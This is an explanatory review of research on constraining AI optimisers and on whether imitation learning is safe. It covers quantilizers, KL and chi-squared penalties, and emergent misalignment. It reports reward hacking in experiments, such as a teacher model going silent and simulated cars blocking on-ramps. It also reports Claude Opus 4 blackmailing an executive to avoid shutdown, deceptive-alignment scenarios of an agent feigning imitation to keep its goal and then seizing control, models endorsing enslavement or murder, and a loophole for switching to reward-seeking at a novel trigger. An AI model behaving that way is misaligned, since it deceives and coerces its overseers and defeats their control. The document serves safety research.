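The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be very good as well as very bad. Suppose a buyer for a shop picks among 100 suppliers at random. One would secretly make the shop $10 million, another would secretly lose it $10 million, and the rest have no hidden effect, so the buyer's average hidden loss is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks suppliers by price picks at random from the cheapest ten. If these include the bad supplier but not the good one, the shop's average hidden loss is $1 million. That loss has no upper limit, because the two hidden effects could be any size and still cancel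 out in the buyer's average.

Carey proved that plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee in this situation. If instead the hidden loss has a known maximum but the hidden benefit doesn't, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or plain imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. *When to use quantilization* concludes that a fully general, autonomous AI faces the unlimited case, since its actions could have huge unforeseen effects, good or bad. A quantilizer may suit a narrower task in which the score and the demonstrations together cover everything important.

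Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score:

- In Mountain Car, the player should drive to a finish line, but the score was how far to the right the car was. There were 901 human demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the score was how far its ankle leaned forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but Carey wanted to rule out a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and collects points indefinitely. There were 380 demonstrations.

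The quantilizers copied only the highest-scoring fraction of the demonstrations, ranging from a half down to a hundredth. Reinforcement learning exploited the flawed score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning every time.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than a copy of all the demonstrations, but the more lenient quantilizers were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory, because that was the only task where the hidden part could never be positive and the guarantee applied. One likely reason for the poor result is a lack of data, since the best hundredth of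 380 pinball games is about four games, too few for a network to learn pinball well.

### A penalty for moving away from the base policy

Developers of language models usually tie the optimiser to its starting point in a softer way. In *KL-regularised reinforcement learning*, training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(system‖base policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the reverse KL, which becomes infinite if the system does anything that the base policy never does. The policy that maximises this total multiplies the base policy's probability of each complete output by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A quantilizer has a sharp cutoff, whereas this policy shifts probability gradually towards higher rewards.

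If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this also limits how much more likely any output can become. The multiplier is at most e^(1/β), and the rescaling can only lower the result, so when β is 0.1, no output becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy exactly matched a careful person's behaviour, anything that person would never do would still have zero probability.

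In practice the base policy is a model trained to predict what people write. This training keeps KL(person‖model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(system‖model) small. But KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the system can still be far from the person, as Cohen and colleagues prove.

Suppose the person never presses a certain button, the model presses it with a probability of 0.5%, and the system copies the model exactly. KL(person‖model) is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats, and KL(system‖model) is zero. But KL(system‖person) is infinite, because the system sometimes presses the button and the person never does. Replacing 0.5% with a smaller positive probability brings KL(person‖model) closer to zero, but KL(system‖person) remains infinite.

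In that example the system is no more dangerous than the model it copies, but an optimiser can be much more dangerous. If pressing the button earns a high reward, the system can press it every time with a KL divergence from the model of only ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats. A million demonstrations can't rule out acts that the person commits three times in a million, and if the model gives the button that probability, pressing it every time means a divergence of 12.7 nats. With a billion demonstrations and a probability of three in a billion, the divergence is 19.6 nats, so a thousand times as much data adds only about 7 nats.

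Quantilizers have the same weakness when their base policy is a model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by asking a language model how a good person would do some task, sampling many answers and returning the best. The quantilizer's ratio bound is then relative to the model. As q shrinks, the selected answers are increasingly ones the model rarely produces, which could include the work of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A commenter replied that quantilizers were only meant to be safer than other ways of optimising, not to make such models safer.

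### A loophole that opens when something new happens

The button calculation assumes that the person's situation stays roughly the same. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about new situations, where an imitator has the least relevant data. It concerns an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a form of Bayesian reasoning in which the hypotheses are computer programs. Each program assigns probabilities to the person's next action. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. After each recorded action, the imitator multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program had assigned to that action. It predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of all the programs' probabilities.

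Suppose an inbox is about to receive its millionth message. The records so far fit the hypothesis that the clerk will carry on as before just as well as the hypothesis that she will carry on until message one million and then do whatever earns the most reward. No earlier email can refute the second hypothesis, implausible as it is, and it takes only a little more code to write down.

The proof turns this into a bound:

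1. Take any program that might describe the clerk. Change it so that it behaves as before until some event happens that has never happened yet, and then searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it.
2. The changed program is longer by at most Δ bits. These cover the code for recognising the event, computing the reward, setting a target for it and running the search. So the changed program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
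3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so the records can't change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same holds for every program. When the event arrives, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that have just switched to pursuing reward.
5. The imitator then gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is never more than Δ ln 2, so the reverse KL isn't either.

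A system under a KL limit can therefore copy the imitator until the event happens, which adds nothing to the KL divergence, and then switch to a nearly optimal policy, which adds at most 0.69Δ nats. This bound holds however the clerk would really behave. It also doesn't grow with the number of actions the system takes afterwards, because the switch adds to the divergence only once.

This is a safety problem only if getting nearly maximal reward would be bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, because the surest way to keep a reward high forever may be to take control of whatever produces it and stop people from interfering.

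The theorem doesn't show that any particular limit is unsafe. A limit of 20 nats allows 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text, and a program that searches for good policies is surely longer than that. But developers often measure the limit in nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit for a system that writes a million tokens is 10,000 nats. That allows about 1,800 characters of code, and a program of that length can do a lot.

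### Why more data barely helps

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because, as simple events happen, they can no longer serve as triggers for a future switch. For example, once the millionth message has arrived, the next switch needs a different trigger, which may take longer code to describe.

It won't be much longer. The number of the next message is always a new event, and writing a number down takes roughly as many bits as it has binary digits. A thousand times as many messages therefore adds about 10 bits, or 7 nats, as in the button calculation. If the system can wait, the description can be even shorter, because some large numbers, such as ten to the hundredth, take less code than a smaller number like 847,203.

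Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. As an illustration, they compare describing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with describing the simplest such thing from your second month of life. Self-driving cars have a practical version of this problem because even enormous sets of recordings don't cover every strange thing that happens on a road.

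The result about growth guarantees only that a very simple new event will happen eventually, perhaps long after the system is switched off. The estimate of 7 nats per thousandfold increase in data is more useful for a system's working life, and it is still discouraging.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. They set up a conversation in which Mixtral wrote a student's lines and the system in training wrote a teacher's. After each student reply, a separate small model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

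The base policy for the teacher was also Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty per token but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weaker penalty was too small to matter once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a stronger one stopped it from learning anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They did three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the teacher hadn't learned to earn much reward.

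The teacher learned to say nothing rather than to encourage the student. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns take up very few tokens, so a silent conversation collects many rewards before it ends. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit in even more empty turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to force the student to stay silent or to change the spacing, but the teacher still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

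GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The first figure in each cell is how often it preferred the more heavily optimised teacher, with a margin of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

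Cohen and colleagues connect this with the missing triangle inequality. A system with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that its base policy does once in about 22,026 (e¹⁰) tries. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, although it was within 10 nats of the model trained on that text.

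This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured the distance to real people, and the 10-nat teacher was silent only some of the time. The 20-nat runs are weaker evidence, because a budget of 20 nats allows a system to do every time what its base policy does once in 485 million tries. A teacher tied directly to real people might therefore have been able to go silent too.

The experiment confirms that a predictive model gives simple, inhuman behaviour enough probability for reinforcement learning to find and amplify it. Cohen and colleagues say that silence was simple for reasons specific to that case, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the policies with the highest reward are simple in general. It also doesn't show a catastrophe, since the worst result was a teacher who seemed condescending.

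They also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budgets at 10 and 20 nats, which halved the budget per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. So a lower KL per token doesn't mean more humanlike behaviour, which matters more as models produce longer outputs.

### Objections to the theorem

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so we may learn little about neural networks from a theorem about it. Cohen and colleagues accept this as the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and that if such a reasoner has this problem, we should expect to see it in AI systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

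I find this partly convincing. Real language models share the feature that matters most to the proof, since softmax never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. But a network may assign a much lower probability than the ideal reasoner does to a clerk changing completely at message one million. Reinforcement learning also can't amplify a behaviour until the model produces it. If the base model would produce some plan once in a trillion samples, it will probably never do so during training, unless partial versions of the plan also earn reward. Partial silence did earn reward, which may be why the teacher learned to stay silent.

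In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that staying close to an imitation is any more limited in new situations than using a reward. They argued that if designers can extrapolate from past rewards, they can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. Another reader answered that rewards extrapolate further, because we can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if we would not have taken some of the steps that led to it. If that is right, the theorem's scenario is more likely, because the reward will still be clear in situations where the imitator has become uncertain.

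A third suggestion was to check whether the output looks normal at several scales, for example by also comparing summaries, because a summary of the silent conversations would look very odd. But summarising the teacher's and Mixtral's transcripts can't increase the KL divergence between them, so a teacher that stays within the limit on full transcripts also stays within it on summaries. Checking summaries would help only with a stricter limit for them, or with a separate model that represents real lessons more accurately than Mixtral does.

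As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues prefer to replace the base policy with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, so that the system avoids anything the person *might* never do.

### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even if the model imitates the person perfectly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and examines how often the base policy produces very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Stock market profits are a common example.

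*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. For example, suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. It then exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ tries. A policy that raises this to once in 100,000 tries, but otherwise behaves like the base policy, gains at least 10 points of average reward, since 10⁻⁵ times a million is 10. Its KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10¹³), or 0.0003 nats.

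If the high rewards come from errors, the system is no more useful than before, because it behaves just like the base policy in 99,999 cases out of 100,000. In the remaining case it does something the base policy would almost never do. The probability of that behaviour has grown by a factor of ten trillion under a KL limit that looks extremely strict, which is a bad failure for a promise about rare disasters. A 0.01-quantilizer with the same base policy could have raised that probability only from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶.

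When rewards are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. If the errors in the reward are also independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy more and more useful.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. For one of the models, they also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the imitation and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible string, so some with more extreme scores may exist.

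Kwa and colleagues' result for light tails seems to conflict with other researchers' experiments, in which chatbots got worse when they were optimised too strongly for a reward model's score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and usefulness aren't independent in practice, so the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain how well this kind of training has worked.

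A reward with a maximum rules out the heavy-tailed failure. One example is an automatic check that marks a program as right or wrong. But capping a reward can introduce another mistake. A trading system with capped rewards gets the same reward whether it loses a thousand dollars or a billion.

### Other ways to measure closeness

Total variation distance would be a worse choice than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a system maximises reward within a limit on total variation from the base policy, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy is the person herself. Moving 1% of the probability to any action adds the same amount to the total variation, however inhuman the action is, so the system moves it to the action with the highest reward.

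The *chi-squared divergence* is stricter than KL. It is calculated by dividing each outcome's probability under the system by its probability under the base policy, averaging that ratio over what the system does, and subtracting one. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so an outcome that is a billion times more likely under the system counts as a billion in the chi-squared average but only 20.7 in KL. A chi-squared limit of 1 keeps the system's probability of an event below about p + √p, where p is the event's probability under the base policy. The nine-email plan, which the inbox owner would carry out once in a billion tries, could then happen about three times in 100,000, compared with 5.9% of the time under a reverse KL limit of 1 nat.

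*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposed chi-squared regularisation for training on human preferences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, extended the idea to other kinds of reinforcement learning and proved a guarantee for it. They assume that the flawed reward has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, they show that

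true gain ≥ (1/r) × [flawed gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

If r is 0.8, the divergence is 1 and the flawed reward has risen by one standard deviation, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation.

The divergence in this formula compares the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which are how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the choice of action in each situation, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost no penalty of that kind can support a similar guarantee. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system that saved money by giving slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its individual actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range, which the base policy rarely allowed.

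They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at the strength that worked best. Higher rewards are better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
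| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the systems exploited the flawed reward in every environment. In the traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. Each of the penalties in the table prevented most of this damage. Penalties on occupancy did better than penalties on actions, but chi-squared penalties were often only slightly better than KL penalties. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty that compared the situations reached but not the actions gave the best result.

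Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward, which a real designer can't see, to choose the best strength for each penalty. They also had to estimate the occupancy divergence with a second network that learns to tell the two policies apart, and such estimates are likely to be least reliable for very rare events.

A stricter penalty also doesn't fix a flawed base policy. If the base policy gives a probability of three in a million to an action the person would never take, a chi-squared limit of 1 still lets the system take it about once in 600 tries.

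## Whether an accurate imitator could still act as no human would

The simplest way to avoid the problems of reward is to train without it. Suppose a company trains a system only to predict what people do, then runs it, and the system is so accurate that nobody can tell its behaviour from a human's in any test they try. Some researchers have argued that even this system might one day cause a catastrophe that no human would.

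Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, disagree, at least about human extinction. Their main argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever taken control of all humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction.
2. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be very easy to tell apart from a human.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

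An advanced imitator will probably not cause extinction in this way. Cohen and Hutter think anyone who claims otherwise must justify every step, since training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people. They suggest that regulators treat imitators more leniently than systems that plan over the long term. Few frontier models would qualify for this leniency, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

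This conclusion is only probable, and it covers only one kind of outcome. An imitator of the inbox owner could give a stranger control of her bank account and still act as some human would, because some humans steal.

Testing and a low average error can't rule out even a takeover that causes extinction. A takeover is easy to recognise once it happens, but if an imitator would attempt one only very rarely, testers may never see an attempt and it will barely affect the forward KL. So the third premise has to mean not only that the average error is low, but also that nothing steers the imitator's rare errors towards disaster, including errors that follow from earlier ones. Each opposing argument describes something that might steer them.

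The first premise has a weakness too. One reader pointed out in an online discussion that nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. One answer is that a faithful copy of a person also copies her inability to write a plan that would work, but then the imitator is safe because it is weak. If a company ran a million fast copies of her, together they might have powers that no person has had, and we couldn't tell from her records how she would use them. The premise's other half, that very few people would accept extinction, would still offer some protection.

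### Planning perfectly and planning like a person

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2019 that an imitator might learn a dangerous kind of planning. People plan, so a system that predicts them well has probably learned to plan too, but it won't have learned exactly the process people use. A person may look only a few weeks ahead, or stop wanting more of something once she has enough. The system might learn to plan without those limits, because a planner without them is simpler to describe.

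Suppose a clerk orders office paper by comparing three suppliers and buying a month's supply from the cheapest. "Get paper as cheaply as possible" is shorter than a full account of how she decides, so a learner that prefers simple explanations might choose it. A sufficiently capable planner with that goal might try to take over the paper industry.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the records would refute this explanation. No human has ever planned so perfectly as to take over the world just to be sure of success. Even very thorough human efforts, such as making ever smaller computer chips, look nothing like that. They think Krueger's argument mixes up two ideas of competence: sensible, somewhat lazy human planning, which fits the records, and unlimited planning, which is dangerous. No single kind of planning both fits the records and is dangerous. If perfect planning happened to fit the records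 in a few situations, the learner would need a clumsy rule for using it there and copying people everywhere else.

This reply can be strong even if the perfect-planning explanation is much shorter. Suppose it is 50 bits shorter, so it starts with 2⁵⁰ times as much weight as the human-planning one. If it gives each of the clerk's orders half the probability that the human-planning explanation does, the two have equal weight after 50 orders. After 100 orders, the human-planning explanation has about a quadrillion times as much weight.

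But this works only if the two explanations predict different orders. If the stockroom holds one month's supply, a clerk who plans a month ahead and a clerk who plans ten years ahead may order the same amounts. An imitator that had learned the ten-year horizon would look perfect until someone gave it a warehouse, and then it might buy ten years' worth of paper. That mistake would be strange but not catastrophic. Krueger himself allowed that an imitator's mistakes might be relatively harmless and its approximation good enough.

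When Cohen raised the point about the records in an online discussion, Krueger called it a very good argument but wasn't sure it settled the matter. He suggested that a neural network might discover planning in an "aha" moment and learn its human limits only later, which would leave a dangerous period. During behaviour cloning, though, the network only assigns probabilities to actions in the records, and nobody carries out its plans. The dangerous period therefore matters mainly if developers use the network too early, or if later training never corrects its behaviour in rare situations.

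### An agent that imitates for its own ends

The *deceptive alignment* argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Applied to imitation, it runs as follows:

1. Training produces a network that contains an agent with a goal of its own.
2. The agent works out that it is part of a program in training, and that training will change it if its output doesn't match what the human did.
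3. It therefore imitates the human throughout training, so that its goal survives.
4. Once developers put the network to use, the agent pursues its goal, perhaps by taking control of humanity.

Such a network would fit the demonstrations as well as an honest imitator does, so no one could use the demonstrations to tell the two apart. However, Hubinger and colleagues argued only that deceptive alignment might happen. Cohen and Hutter add that the paper's examples are about reinforcement learning, so they themselves had to adapt the argument to imitators.

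Their first reply is that the agent has no reason to form the beliefs in step 2. During training, it has never seen its output affect the outside world. It only needs to understand a short computation that takes in a situation and produces a prediction. It doesn't need to believe that the world goes on after that computation ends, or that some later version of the network is still "it".

This reply is weaker for language models, because their training text contains many descriptions of how developers train and deploy AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work on models that recognise when they are in training. Those models have usually had other training besides imitation, but a pure predictor of the same text would have been trained on the same descriptions.

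The second reply is that training would gradually remove the agent. To match the human, the network must contain a part that computes what the human would do. During training the agent only ever approves that part's answer, so the network would predict just as well without it. Training adjusts all the network's parameters to improve its predictions, so it should repurpose the agent's parameters for something that helps more. The agent can't prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve the answer, which gives it almost no control over how training changes a large number of parameters.

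Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Even if the agent shares parameters with the imitating part, they expect the agent to decay, much as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would get worse at music if its training continued with pictures alone. It is unclear how fast that would happen. If the agent's machinery barely reduces the network's accuracy, training exerts little pressure to remove it.

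In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, two characters argue about the intuition behind this dispute. Doomimir, the pessimist, compares a language model to an actress who plays a drunk without being drunk. Simplicia replies that safety requires only that the actress stay in character. Doomimir answers that a con man may repay a $5 loan so that you will lend him more. Simplicia objects that this assumes an agent that has a model of a nice person and uses it for its own purposes, whereas in a language model there is nothing besides the model.

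Good behaviour in training can't show which candidate model of a person is right. But an imitator that asks the person for help whenever its candidate models disagree could limit how often a hidden agent can act.

Cohen and Hutter also answer three other arguments about dangerous processes inside a predictor:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor must choose what to think about, and that the part which chooses might seize control of the world to make its predictions more accurate, but that part has only ever seen its choices affect the computation it belongs to.
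- Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert harmful "mistakes", but a simpler explanation always produces the same data without those beings.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning contains the ability to plan and would use it to gain control, but a simulated plan has no effect unless something carries it out.

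### Playing the part of a dangerous AI

The third major argument does not depend on a hidden agent. In a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, a text-predicting AI comes to believe that its recent actions are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It predicts that such a story continues with the AI taking over the world.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has little reason to believe this unless someone deliberately starts such a story, because its training text actually came from humans on Earth. Even then, the predictor will write what a human author would write. A human author can describe an AI taking over an imaginary world, but can't write a plan that would take over the real one. If a computer carried out every command the author wrote for the AI character, the character still wouldn't take over the real world.

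This is a good reply about extinction, but it fails for harms that an author knows how to cause. A novelist who writes a convincing blackmail letter for a villain does nothing wrong, because the letter only goes into a book. If a language model predicts the same letter and a program sends whatever the model writes, someone gets blackmailed. The model has predicted the text perfectly and still done something the novelist wouldn't do, because its words get sent to a real person and hers don't.

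Tice and colleagues tested whether training text about AI changes how a model behaves when it plays an AI. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

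They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly training a successor to share its own goals. Only some of the situations matched ones in the invented documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
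| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results weaken part of Cohen and Hutter's reply, since the words "You are an AI assistant" were enough to make text about AI matter, without a story about a superintelligence. But the evidence that bad examples do harm is mixed. Removing discussion of AI helped, while adding bad examples made little difference, and none on the questions that didn't match them. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% and 51% may partly reflect models with no strong tendency either way. Adding good examples had a much larger effect.

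The good examples still made a difference after Tice and colleagues trained all four models further on example answers and human-style preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. Oddly, the model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train a model away from behaviour it has already learned. These were small models answering two-option questions, with one training run for each kind of text, so the results are better evidence of tendencies than of what a capable system would do.

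A similar explanation has been offered for a much larger model, Claude Opus 4. In a test, it monitored the email of a fictional company, learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and resorted to blackmail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic traced this behaviour to science fiction in the training text. Claude isn't a pure imitator, so the case illustrates the character argument but doesn't show that imitation alone caused the behaviour.

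Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training Claude on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail but didn't improve its results on a separate assessment. Demonstrations of good behaviour often weren't enough. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wrote for it, helped even though they looked nothing like the tests.

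### How much of a person's goodness an imperfect copy keeps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic about AI than Christiano. But in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, he too accepts that an exact imitation of a person would be as trustworthy as that person, unlike a reinforcement learner that seeks the person's approval.

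He illustrates the advantage with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send secret phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add such extras, because the programmer wouldn't add them.

Yudkowsky's question was how quickly this advantage disappears as the copy gets worse. He thought it depends on the kind of error:

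- If the copy acts exactly like Christiano but is 5 IQ points less intelligent, it is still very unlikely to hide anything in the program.
- If the copy is close only in the sense that its outputs differ from his by a small numerical distance, a clever adversary could fit something harmful into that distance.
- If the copy merely passes as human when people examine it, there is no protection against any harm that people can't detect.

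The last case resembles the game with Eva, in which the AI learns only to avoid differences that the judge can recognise.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. A program that plays Go exactly as a particular master did is harder to build than one that beats him. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy a person exactly might therefore already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and developers would have to trust it before they had the safe copy.

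One way to avoid trusting a single predictor would be to train many and drop those that real behaviour contradicts. Yudkowsky estimated how many observations this would take. Suppose a dishonest predictor moves one millionth of its probability from what people really do to harmful messages. Each observation of a real person then lowers its odds relative to an honest predictor by one part in a million, so it takes about seven million observations to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. In his example, each observation was a person thinking for a day, so seven million observations would require about 19,000 years of human thought. Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of observations for each bad predictor, though he had other doubts about using many predictors.

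Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and that he couldn't rely on it, but he disagreed about what imperfect copies would do. He argued that a system would become harmful only if something in it was optimising for a harmful result. If developers could prevent that by using other AI systems to inspect the imitator's reasoning, he thought the imitator would "mess up all over the place" without working against anyone. He considered both this inspection and reliable worst-case behaviour to be hard, unsolved problems.

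### When the errors have a theme

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* partly show what such errors look like. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers to programming requests, each containing a security flaw with no comment about it. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

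Its behavior also changed on topics unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user take expired medicine, said that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a killer. On eight ordinary questions like these, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

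Betley and colleagues found that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. So the insecure code alone wasn't the cause. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people unsafe code, and then to have acted like that assistant elsewhere.

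The result bears mainly on the third premise, that advanced imitators imitate well. In this last stage the model learned by imitation alone, and none of its 6,000 examples recommended murder. The effect was also stronger in more capable models, the opposite of what we would expect if the premise were true. One could reply that the model extended the pattern sensibly, since someone who secretly sabotages strangers' programs may well give cruel advice too. If so, the model accurately imitated a character that its developers hadn't chosen.

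Christiano's picture of harmless blunders doesn't fit these results well, because the errors shared a theme rather than being random nonsense. But Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so it also gives little support to the story of an agent that waits for its chance.

The effect doesn't depend on the training that turns a predictor into a chatbot. Betley and colleagues also found it in a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained. That model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web program. In that setting, it is sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from another piece of insecure code.

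The follow-up work partly supports both sides of the argument with Krueger. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarises a study in which broad misbehaviour fitted the training examples better than misbehaviour limited to the narrow task, and was harder to disrupt. This supports Krueger's idea that a learner may adopt a simple general explanation over a complicated accurate one, although the general explanation here was a bad character rather than a perfect planner. But Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which broad misbehaviour appeared only if at least 75% of the examples were insecure. This fits the reply that a learner has to account for all its data, since enough ordinary examples ruled out the bad character.

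### Traits that pass through numbers

A developer can't always prevent all this by reading the demonstrations and removing anything harmful. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They kept only sequences in the right format and trained a second copy of the same model to imitate 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

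For the teacher, Cloud and colleagues then used a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code. It wrote number sequences, and they removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models whose teachers were well behaved. In another test, the misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems, and they kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that endorsed eliminating humanity.

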